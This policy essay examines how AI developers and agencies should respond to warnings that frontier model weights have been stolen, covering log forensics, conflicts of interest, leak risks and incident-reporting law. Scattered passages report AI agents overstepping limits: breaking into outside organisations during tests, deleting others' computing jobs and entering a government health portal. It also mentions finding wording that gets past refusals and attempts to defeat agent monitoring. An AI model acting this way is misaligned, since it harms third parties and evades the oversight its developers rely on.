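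Next, the developer can prepare for misuse. It knows what the model can do, so it can tell the government which abilities are most dangerous without filters. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can give trusted defenders more time with it, so that they can find and fix some of the flaws before the thief uses them. This is promising against hacking but much less so against biological weapons, where governments may need years to build better defences.

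A theft can also weaken the safeguards on the developer's own service. A thief who has the weights can privately test vast numbers of requests to find wording that gets past the model's refusals, and some of that wording may work on the public version. Filters that run separately from the model would still offer some protection. The developer should strengthen them and consider retiring the stolen model early, though retiring it would inconvenience customers and wouldn't affect the thief's copy.

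Tracing the copy is worthwhile if it takes little effort. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* studies forensic watermarks, which are marks hidden in the weights that could help a developer recognise its model elsewhere. These watermarks might show which company ended up with the model, or which internal copy it came from, but they can't remove the stolen copy.

Deleting the copy would be better, if someone can do it before the thief moves the file. According to a 2021 account in Wired, an RSA analyst traced the stolen secrets to a rented server and was about to delete them when the thieves moved the file. A developer shouldn't attempt this alone, because breaking into someone else's server is generally illegal and could ruin an agency's operation. It should quickly pass on any server address it finds, since police can ask the hosting company to disconnect the machine. Even if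 a deletion succeeds, other copies may exist.

Governments can also punish the thief or whoever uses the model. A 2015 US executive order allows sanctions for serious cyber theft of trade secrets, including against foreign companies that knowingly use the stolen secrets. Sanctions could hurt a company that wants American customers, investors or chips. They would do much less to an intelligence service using the model in secret, and officials might have to reveal evidence to justify imposing them. Sanctions may still deter the next buyer, but a developer shouldn't count on them to limit the damage from this theft.

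### When the logs show nothing

A developer may search carefully and find no trace of the reported theft. The agency could be wrong, having misread a boast or mistaken a distilled model for the original. The theft could also be real, but the intruder may have hidden it well or the developer may never have recorded the relevant activity.

AI companies may be missing the records they need. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic that turned off filters for biological weapons on its contractors' platforms also turned off the logging of dangerous requests. Anyone checking those logs would have found nothing, however many such requests there had been. The Next Web reports that Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the transcripts. It used a model to search roughly 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197. After setting aside those from its own teams and from deliberate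 tests, staff had 62 to read. In another case, Anthropic couldn't confirm why an AI agent had deleted other people's computing jobs, because it had no monitoring record to check, according to ai.rud.is.

As an invented example, suppose the developer thinks a warning has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and that its search would find a real theft 70 per cent of the time and never mistake ordinary activity for one. If it finds nothing, the chance of a theft falls to about 17 per cent:

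P(theft | nothing found) = (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6) ≈ 0.17

If the logs covered only half the relevant machines, the search might find a real theft 35 per cent of the time, and the chance that the weights had been stolen would still be about 30 per cent after an empty search. The developer should therefore tell the agency which systems it searched and which had no logs. If it reports only that it found nothing, both sides could stop investigating too soon.

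The developer can also look for new evidence instead of rereading the old logs. It could place a fake copy of the weights where no employee has reason to go, and wait for someone to open it. RAND recommends such decoys but says many experts consider them ineffective. If someone opened the decoy, that would be strong evidence of an intrusion. A skilled intruder may well recognise it, though, so the developer can't conclude much if nobody does.

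If the agency can watch the receiving server, it and the developer could try a more direct test. The developer would briefly slow outbound traffic from one group of machines at a time, and the agency would report whether the arriving data slowed too. This could locate a transfer that the logs had missed, but it might make the thief suspicious.

How long to keep up the response depends on what each measure costs. Preserving logs and tightening traffic limits on storage are cheap enough to continue for weeks on a doubtful warning. Stopping a large training run is not. A cluster of 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each would waste about $34 million if it sat idle for a week:

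100,000 × $2 × 168 hours = $33.6 million

Developers have accepted long pauses for other safety reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks in 2026 after its models attacked outside organisations during tests. Anthropic had confirmed incidents to justify that pause, but a developer that searched after a warning and found no sign of compromise would not. Such a developer could often isolate the weights and let the training continue.

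False alarms also hurt people. If the warning mentions a contractor's account, the contractor may be innocent and someone else may have stolen their password. The developer can suspend the account without accusing its owner, and keep the name within the response team.

The developer and the agency should set a date, perhaps a week away, to decide which measures to lift. If neither has found anything new by then, the developer can reasonably restore normal work while keeping the tighter traffic limits and the saved logs. The agency may get a better lead months later, and the developer will need those logs to check it.

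## Conflicts of interest when the developer holds the weights

When an agency warns a developer about a theft, it is asking the victim to investigate itself. The developer holds the weights and the logs, and only its staff can disconnect the machines. A warning doesn't give the agency the right to inspect those machines or order anyone to act. The agency could ask a court for a search warrant, but FBI agents would still need the developer's engineers to explain the systems.

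*Supporting Security of Large AI Models Against Theft*, a student's 2023 memo to CISA, argues that developers will protect their models less than the public would want, because much of the harm from a stolen model falls on other people. The thief may also use the model in a country where the developer never expected to sell much. For example, Chinese intelligence could run a stolen American model for years without taking any customers from its developer. The author admits the memo was rushed, but this argument is standard economics.

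Some invented numbers show when the difference matters. Suppose that stopping a large training run for a week, at a cost of $34 million, would prevent a theft that would otherwise cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. The public would want the developer to stop training if the chance of a theft was above about 0.6 per cent. A developer that counted only its own losses would wait until the chance was above 7 per cent:

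34 / (500 + 5,000) ≈ 0.006

34 / 500 ≈ 0.07

On these numbers, the two sides would disagree only about weak warnings. But if a spy agency used the model in secret, the developer might lose just $50 million, and its threshold would then be 68 per cent. The conflict is therefore worst when a state steals the weights, which is also when the government is likely to release the least evidence.

### Warnings that reach the thief

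Warning a company can tip off the suspect, as happened at Twitter. In late 2015 Western officials reportedly warned Twitter that one of its engineers had agreed to spy on users for Saudi Arabia (Engadget, 2018). Twitter confronted him on 2 December, took his work laptop and escorted him out of the building, according to SecureWorld. The Justice Department alleges that he asked others to help him flee, left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way. NZ Herald reports that Twitter found no direct evidence that he had handed over data.

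Twitter did what was best for its users, since the engineer could no longer open their accounts, but the FBI lost its suspect. A developer warned about an employee faces the same choice, and when weights are at stake it should cut off the employee's access even if the police would rather wait. It can do this quietly, for example by making everyone on the team reapply for access to the weights. It should also tell the FBI before anyone interviews the suspect.

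Google had a similar problem in December 2023, when a company investigator interviewed Linwei Ding, an engineer who had been copying files about its AI technology. SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024) reports that he promptly resigned and bought a one-way ticket to Beijing, and that the FBI then intervened. A jury later convicted him. According to the charges, a colleague had been swiping Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China. A colleague willing to do that might also have passed a warning on to him.

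An agency can reduce the risk of alerting the thief by warning people who couldn't have committed the theft. Suppose 50 employees can copy the weights, the thief is equally likely to be any of them, and five of them are on the response team. The thief then has a 10 per cent chance of hearing about the warning. If the team includes only one of the 50, the chance falls to 2 per cent. It can't easily fall to zero, because somebody with access normally has to stop the transfer.

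### Company chat and AI assistants

Even a trustworthy recipient may discuss the warning where an intruder can read it. In October 2026 The Washington Post reported on a draft report by Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral had tested Anthropic's systems through a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software, then turned to commercial software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Post's story, AI agents then found routes to meeting transcripts, salary details and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, in less than 12 hours.

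Anthropic said that Cathedral hadn't reached any weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, it added that its monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access the same day. This is fairly reassuring about the weights but less so about warnings, because a spy with the same access could have followed the company's response to an FBI call without reaching the weights.

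According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI and Anthropic both do much of their work on Slack, so avoiding it would be a real burden. Some staff still favor avoiding it. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that an Anthropic developer resigned in September, saying publicly that the company was taking unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary workplace messengers.

AI assistants that can read internal messages make company chat even riskier, because an intruder could ask one about the investigation as easily as an insider could. These assistants may also have security flaws. Slack (2024) fixed one in its AI feature that, in limited circumstances, could have let someone with an account in the same workspace trick other users into giving up data. The company had no evidence that anyone had used it to access customer data.

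A note-taking assistant that works properly could do as much damage. If it joins the emergency call, it may save a transcript where many employees can search for it. If the suspected thief is one of the developer's own AI agents, like the ones that probably attacked Hugging Face, that agent might have permission to read the plan for stopping it.

The FBI should therefore visit or phone, and ask the recipient not to create a calendar entry. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder had allegedly used a company tool to look up calendars, schedules and meeting rooms, according to ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office*. The response team should work on separate laptops with no connection to the company's chat or its usual AI assistants. Without those assistants the team would search logs more slowly, but it could recover most of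 the lost speed by running a model on an isolated machine with copies of the logs.

The agency also needs to know whom to call without relying on the company's directory, because an intruder who can edit the directory could replace the security chief's number and receive the warning instead. The agency and each person on the contact list should keep copies outside company systems, on paper if necessary. Besides the deputies and the call-back number, the list should give personal phone numbers and a code phrase agreed in person. It should also show who can access the weights, so that the agency can avoid contacting those people. The contact outside the security team could be a board member or an outside lawyer. The list should be short because it would be valuable to foreign spies.

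### Reasons to doubt or delay

A warning can arrive at a bad time for the developer. Anthropic filed for a public share sale around the time the Cathedral breach became public. A developer in that position could lose billions of dollars in market value by announcing a theft that turned out not to have happened. It may also have promised its customers prompt notice of any breach, and its lawyers may worry that an honest reply to the FBI will be used in a lawsuit.

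The executives could delay without lying, by asking the agency for more evidence or handing the question to a slow internal review. Duties to report breaches or inform investors often begin only when a company concludes that something serious has happened, so the company has a reason to avoid concluding that.

Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a developer was stalling or honestly unsure. When Bloomberg reported the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic said that it was "investigating a report", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic may well have had nothing more to say at that stage, but a company that wanted to stall could have used the same words.

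OpenAI's 2023 breach is the best-known case of a developer keeping an incident from the authorities. Early that year, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times story that revealed the breach in July 2024.

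OpenAI executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker hadn't stolen any information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that they also didn't believe the hacker was connected to a foreign government, and that they didn't tell the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, wrote to the board that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 but said his concerns about security weren't the reason.

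OpenAI told its entire staff about the breach, so it wasn't trying very hard to hide it. No agency is publicly known to have warned OpenAI, so the case also doesn't show that a developer would ignore a warning. It is worrying that OpenAI decided for itself whether a foreign government was involved, because the FBI could have compared the hacker's servers and methods with those in other investigations and OpenAI couldn't.

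Developers also have a strong reason to act on a warning, since a rival with a copy of the weights could undercut them. Google says it quickly referred Ding's case to law enforcement. In late September 2026, OpenAI's security team found the hidden recorder and referred it to the FBI, which arrested the engineer on 9 October. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that Anthropic told federal officials about Cathedral's findings.

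Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which it was at fault. On 24 July 2026 it discovered that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, and on 27 July it began notifying them (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. But Anthropic only began looking after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and the earliest break-in dated from April.

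These examples all come from cases that became public, so developers may be less open than they appear here. Still, the examples suggest that a developer is more likely to play down a theft than to hide it completely. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, while Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. An agency that asks a developer how bad an intrusion is will probably get a reassuring answer. It would learn more by asking which machines the developer has searched and how far back the logs go.

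### A government with several roles

A government that warns a developer may also be testing or buying its models, investigating the company or trying to restrict it. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting past the model's safeguards). It restored both models on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman describes the government's handling as seemingly "punitive and arbitrary" and writes that trust between the two sides is low.

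Suppose the FBI had called Anthropic that July to warn that someone might be copying Mythos. Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably have asked whether a frank answer would lead to another order. Taking the model offline might be right if the thief was using the machines that served customers. It would help much less once the thief had a copy, but officials under pressure might order it anyway.

Anthropic has also had a dispute with the Pentagon, which restricted the use of the company's technology after Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Arab48's *موظفون سابقون في إدارة ماسك يخترقون أنظمة "أنثروبيك" بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) describes the dispute. Under Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, a developer that kept up such a dispute could lose its government contracts and even its subcontracting work.

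The memorandum makes an exception for sharing threat intelligence, apparently so that this work can continue during a political dispute. But the White House requires the head of the agency to report each exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. An agency head might hesitate to sign such a letter on behalf of a company the president had just criticised. It would be better to exempt security warnings, and the arrangements for delivering them, from the rule altogether.

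Being the developer's customer can also make it harder for the government to protect the weights. NSPM-11 says that no company should be able to disable, or materially change without the government's approval, an AI system on which the armed forces depend. If a thief were copying weights from machines that served the Pentagon, the developer would want to disconnect the machines at once, but a contract with this restriction might require it to ask the Pentagon first. The contract should allow the developer to disconnect them during a theft and explain afterwards.

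The Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, also has conflicting roles. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle the department's allegations that it had favoured temporary visa holders over American workers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* (2026). Within weeks, OpenAI asked the FBI for help with the hidden recorder, so the dispute evidently didn't prevent cooperation. But investigating an insider may require personnel files, including employees' nationalities and visas. If the FBI had asked for those files while the discrimination case was open, OpenAI's lawyers would have had a reason to object.

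A developer may also doubt a warning because the group issuing it stands to benefit, but it can still check the evidence. Cathedral has recently won cybersecurity contracts from three federal agencies and works with the administration on scenarios for AI attacks, so an alarming report could be good for its business. The flaws were real, though, and Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the problems.

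Anthropic's decision to brief officials in October, less than four months after the takedown ended, is a hopeful sign. But the company had already cut off Cathedral by then, and telling the government about a theft still in progress would require more trust.

### Surveillance and state control

A precise warning may lead a developer to wonder how the government got its information. If the FBI knows which contractor's account a thief is using, an agency may have read the thief's messages, or it may be watching the developer's own network. The FBI usually can't tell the developer which. Foreign customers who send the developer confidential documents would care a great deal which it was.

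American technology companies have some reason to be suspicious of intelligence agencies. In 2013 The Washington Post reported, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and GCHQ had tapped the links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their data centres abroad. AI developers that rent computing power in several countries could fear similar tapping.

Most warnings are more likely to come from the thief's own servers and messages than from the developer's network, and inside the United States agencies generally need consent or a court order to monitor a company's traffic. If the FBI reassured developers whenever a warning didn't come from watching their networks, they could infer from its silence when one did. It would be better for the agencies to explain in advance what monitoring the law allows, and never to comment on the source of any particular warning.

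Developers may also fear that warnings will strengthen the case for state control. An anonymous senior official told The Washington Post that Cathedral's report had circulated among agencies and raised national security concerns. According to Inc. Russia, the official compared the importance of Anthropic's technology to that of nuclear weapons. Free Press Journal reports that Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, said in December that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" to protect themselves. An executive might reasonably expect repeated warnings to lead to government supervision of the weights.

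Keeping quiet is a risky way for a developer to avoid state control. If it ignored a warning and the theft later became public, the case for state control would be much stronger than if it had responded well. Some new controls would also be reasonable. Since other people bear much of the harm from a theft, minimum security standards for weights could push developers closer to what the public would want. But the government should argue for those standards openly. If officials used each warning to demand concessions, developers would have a good reason to reveal as little as possible in reply.

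### Separating warnings from enforcement

Hersman wants "clear firewalls" to stop officials using shared threat information to punish companies. Her proposed fusion centre would have no role in law enforcement or in collecting foreign intelligence. Companies would give it evidence of foreign targeting and suspicious behaviour, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. Withholding proprietary information would be awkward after a theft of weights, because the most useful logs contain proprietary details of how the developer stores its models.

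Other fields have tried such separation. American pilots send confidential reports of safety mistakes to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalise them. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has agreed to seek a hacking victim's consent before giving the data protection regulator information the victim shared in confidence. A British developer can therefore ask the NCSC for help with less fear that what it says will reach the regulator.

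The United States can't copy this exactly while the FBI both warns companies and investigates crimes. It could instead let officials use a developer's reply to catch the thief, but not to fine the developer or take away its contracts. But officials may need to act on what they learn in other ways. If a reply showed that someone had stolen a model able to help make biological weapons, a sensible rule would still let the government prepare for an attack.

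A firewall would therefore have to allow protective measures and forbid punishment, but the takedown in June shows how easily people can disagree about whether a measure is protective or punitive. Officials could call the takedown a safety measure, while Anthropic may have seen it as a penalty. A partial solution is to require an official who had no part in the warning to approve any order based on the developer's reply. That official would have to give written reasons and let the developer respond, within hours if necessary.

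### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from certain lawsuits or penalties if it behaves in a specified way. Hersman suggests one for companies that share information in good faith, similar to the protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. She points out that export control law can make it safer for a company to stay silent, because sharing controlled technical findings may lead to civil or criminal penalties.

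For stolen weights, a safe harbour could cover a developer that acknowledged the warning within an hour, preserved its logs and reported honestly what it had searched. Customers and shareholders who sued the company couldn't then use its reply to the agency as evidence. They could still use the original logs and sue over poor security before the theft. If the safe harbour covered poor security too, developers would have even less reason to guard their weights.

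A safe harbour would reassure a developer's lawyers more than its executives, because it can't protect the share price or prevent embarrassment. A short period of confidentiality would help more with those, and often makes sense anyway because a public announcement could alert the thief.

### Officials and auditors inside the company

Firewalls and safe harbours make it less risky for a developer to reply honestly, but they don't help an agency check whether the reply is true. The government could solve that by posting its own staff at the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants, and normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. A cleared official at an AI developer could read a top-secret report, talk to the storage team minutes later, and see whether the company acted on the warning.

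Stationing a government official permanently at a developer, with extensive access, would revive worries about surveillance. Foreign customers might leave, and foreign spies would have another person to recruit. The official might spend years waiting for a warning that never came, and be tempted in the meantime to pass on commercial secrets or opinions about the company's models. It would be reasonable to invite officials in during a theft, or to station them permanently at a site that builds models only for the government, but a permanent official seems excessive as a general rule for developers.

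An outside auditor is a better compromise. The agency and the developer would choose a security company in advance, and a few of its staff would obtain clearances and learn the developer's systems. When a warning came, they would read the classified version, check the developer's search, and tell the agency whether it had been thorough. The agency wouldn't receive the logs. Developers already let outsiders examine some internal controls. According to thezvi, the research organisation METR has tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents by trying to defeat it.

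The auditor would have to be independent of both the developer and the agency, which is hard to arrange. Anthropic says that Cathedral broke the rules of its testing programme by not disclosing everything it did inside the company's systems, while Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral's federal contracts make it harder for outsiders to know whom to believe. An auditor should have no other contracts with either the developer or the agency, and should receive the same fee whatever it finds. Its staff would also be a new target for anyone who wanted the weights, so they should be able to read the relevant logs but not copy the model.

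An auditor would be most useful when the two sides disagree. Suppose the Californian developer searches for a night and finds nothing, while the NSA can still see data arriving at the Dutch server. The developer may suspect the NSA is mistaken, and the NSA may suspect the developer hasn't looked very hard. An auditor with a clearance and access to the logs could find out which is right before the thief copies much more.

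## Reporting back and warning others

An agency that warns a developer about stolen weights needs a reply, because the developer's logs contain evidence the agency can't see from outside. But no US law appears to require a developer to investigate such a warning or reply to it. Three states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, but these laws cover a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

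### What a reply should contain

In the hypothetical Californian case, the NSA can see data arriving at the Dutch server, and the developer can check whether the data is its weights. It may find a thief using the contractor's account, or it may find an unusual backup that an engineer had permission to make. Either finding helps the NSA judge how much to trust the same source next time.

The developer can also work out what the thief took. The government would worry much more about a complete copy of an unreleased model than about part of an old one. If the reply includes hashes of the copied files, agencies can look for those files on other servers.

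The developer's reply may also reveal other victims. Suppose the contractor works for a staffing firm that supplies two other AI developers. The NSA may not know this, but once the developer mentions it, the FBI could call both companies the same day.

The developer shouldn't wait to report back until it can answer everything. On the first evening, it may know only that the account exists and that it has cut off traffic from model storage. It can report that immediately and add the rest later.

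### Whether a developer has to answer

A 2022 federal law on cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure comes closest to imposing a duty to reply. It lets CISA question a company it believes has failed to report an incident, and subpoena the company if it doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours. This power depends on detailed rules that CISA was due to finish in 2025 but postponed. It is unclear whether the rules would cover a frontier developer.

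State law may create an indirect duty to investigate warnings. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer's framework promised to investigate credible reports of theft, ignoring such a report from the FBI would break the law. But each developer writes its own framework and could leave that promise out.

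From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require large developers to give the state three named contacts to receive government inquiries about the act. An agency with no contact at a developer could ask New York for the names. The contacts may well be compliance lawyers, though, and the act sets no deadline for answering an inquiry.

### State laws that require an injury

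SB 53 defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury". The RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same words. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026 and that it takes effect in January 2027.

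If the Californian developer confirmed that a thief had copied all its weights, but nobody had yet used them to hurt anyone, none of these laws would require it to report the theft. They do require a report within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it has already hurt someone, so a developer could believe that the thief was about to use the model in a deadly attack and still have no duty under these laws to tell anyone.

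Suppose criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital six months later, and a patient dies. The developer would have to report the theft to California within 15 days of discovering that it had become a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois would require a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe this. But the developer might never learn that the criminals had used its model, and a report after the attack could do little to stop them.

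An exception may apply if an AI agent stole the weights without human supervision. The laws also cover an unsupervised AI cyberattack or theft that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and "property" includes intangible property. The developer could argue that it hasn't lost the weights, since it still has the original. New York's act also excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares.

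Even a compulsory report would contain little detail. California asks for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), by the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena, argues that developers should have to report model theft even when it has caused no harm, and that agencies need powers to obtain the details.

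The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions can produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones. This is a reasonable concern about minor faults in AI systems, but thefts of frontier weights should be rare enough for officials to read every report.

### Rules that cover a theft without injury

An American developer might have to report a theft to the European Union before it had any duty to tell the US government. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. They also agree to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but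 Meta refused.

A developer might still dispute whether the code covers a theft that has hurt nobody, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. But the code explicitly mentions weights, so it is safer to assume that it requires a report.

Companies listed on US stock markets may also have to tell their investors. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision. Google's parent company would find it hard to argue that the theft of its best model wasn't material. A privately owned developer wouldn't have to make this disclosure.

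A public filing could alert the thief, so the rule allows a delay for national security. The Attorney General can postpone disclosure for up to 30 days, then for another 30, and in extraordinary cases for a further 60. The FBI handles requests for a delay and wants companies to submit them as soon as they decide an incident is material, or earlier. An agency that warns a listed developer should mention this option in the first call, because four business days is little time to get a decision from the Attorney General.

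Two bills in the House of Representatives would require reports to the Commerce Department even if nobody had been hurt. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would give developers 72 hours to report once they had good reason to believe that someone had gained unauthorised access to weights or copied them. A company that broke the rule could be fined up to $1 million a day.

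The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to report, with a shorter deadline for imminent or ongoing dangers. It would also cover attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success, and some near misses that the developer's own safeguards did nothing to prevent. If an FBI call was the only reason a theft failed, the developer would probably have to report the attempt.

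The table applies these rules to the same case, in which a thief has copied the weights and no harm is visible yet.

| Rule | Must the developer report? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | No, unless death or injury results | 15 days from discovery | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, unless death or injury results | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
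| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | No, unless death or injury results | 72 hours | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU code of practice | Probably, if it has signed | 5 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| US securities rule | Yes, if it is listed and the theft is material | 4 business days after deciding that it is material | The public |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | 72 hours | Commerce Department |
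| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Yes, if the department has designated the model | 7 days or less | Commerce Department |

### The Medicare portal

Sometimes the AI company has the evidence and a government is the victim. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the intrusion.

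Part of this delay came before OpenAI knew anything, so a reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened that part. Better monitoring might have shortened it, as might a warning from Australia if officials there had noticed the agent first. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours would have saved at least a week.

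The dates don't show why OpenAI took so long. It may have been checking what the agent had done. In July, Anthropic took only three days to begin notifying the organisations that its models had broken into. The state laws might not have made OpenAI act any faster, since they mostly apply only when there is physical injury or enormous losses. Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the laws covered even the attack on Hugging Face.

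A developer warned about its own weights could also spend weeks investigating before it replied. A deadline for the reply should therefore be counted from the arrival of the warning rather than the end of the investigation.

### Who else needs to know

The developer's cloud providers are usually the most urgent to tell, because the thief may be inside their networks and they may hold logs that they will soon delete. Any outside evaluator with a copy of the weights also needs to know, because the thief may have broken into its systems or may try to next. The developer can normally contact these organisations itself, and its contracts may require it to. It should first check that the suspected thief doesn't work for one of them.

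Other developers need to know how the thief got in, but not necessarily which company the thief robbed. The Frontier Model Forum's members could share those details under their existing agreement, which lets them use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes. But the six members the Forum listed in May 2026 didn't include xAI or Mistral. The FBI could pass the same details to those companies without naming the victim.

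State officials are less well placed to warn other AI companies. California's law lets the state forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't provide for warning other companies. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should be able to alert potentially vulnerable companies.

The intelligence agencies would normally decide whether to tell allied governments. In the Californian case, the Dutch police could seize the server, so they may need to know before most of the developer's staff do. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets European officials share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. If a developer reported a theft to the AI Office, such an agreement could help the details reach American officials who hadn't heard about it.

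A public warning can usually wait, because most people can't do anything about stolen weights. This changes if the thief starts using the model in attacks that people can guard against. Customers should also hear promptly if the thief took their data, and privacy laws may require the developer to tell them.

It makes sense to tell people in stages, because every additional recipient could leak the news. As an invented example, suppose that each organisation has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five organisations and 45 per cent with 30:

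1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

Some reporting rules would quickly increase the number of people who know about an incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sign up to receive every incident report. Sharing reports this widely would help with oversight, but it would be unwise while the NSA was still watching the thief's server.

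### Limits on passing it on

A developer generally controls what it finds in its own logs, and the originating agency controls its intelligence, but a warning can make it unclear who controls a particular finding. If the developer finds the Dutch server's address in its logs only because the FBI told it where to look, sharing the address with a cloud provider could still expose the NSA's source. The handling rules in the warning should therefore cover sharing with outside companies as well as with the developer's own staff.

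Antitrust law is less of an obstacle than developers may fear. It mainly stops competitors from coordinating on things like prices and release dates. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A developer could tell its rivals that thieves had exploited a backup tool but should leave out that they took a model due for release in March.

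Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June 2026 that developers still need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share. He also asked when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had voluntarily given to agencies (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but those exemptions wouldn't cover a voluntary reply to the FBI.

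Contracts can also delay warnings. A developer may have promised a supplier not to discuss the supplier's security flaws, even though other customers need to hear about them. The developer could negotiate an exception for emergencies now, while neither side is in a hurry.

### Whether a reply should be compulsory

A duty to reply would make the most difference with a developer that didn't want to investigate. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, the time limit for reporting starts only when a developer knows enough to believe a theft has occurred. A duty to reply would start with the warning and apply even if the developer found nothing.

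The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies share less when they fear penalties, or when sharing may trigger a legal duty to report. This is convincing for information that companies volunteer, because they can withhold it, but less so for government warnings, because the FBI can call a developer without its agreement.

A developer could still make itself harder to warn. It could refuse a partnership with the NSA, send every government call to an outside lawyer, or keep fewer logs so it had less to report. Officials might also hesitate to pass on a tentative suspicion if each call started a legal process.

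As an invented example, suppose that developers give prompt and useful replies to 70 per cent of warnings when replying is voluntary, and to 95 per cent when it is compulsory. The duty would reduce the number of useful replies only if it prevented more than about 26 per cent of warnings from getting through:

1 − 0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.26

That much avoidance seems unlikely with so few companies, especially if the duty covered only specific, written warnings about frontier weights. A duty to answer every government question about security would be much easier to abuse, and developers would have better reasons to resist it.

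The Forum also warns that a short deadline leads to unreliable reports if it assumes the company has finished its investigation. A reply due within 24 hours should therefore cover only who is in charge, whether the company has preserved its logs, what it has searched, and whether it has stopped any suspicious transfers. A fuller account could follow within a week. The government could fine a developer for staying silent or lying, but not for finding nothing.

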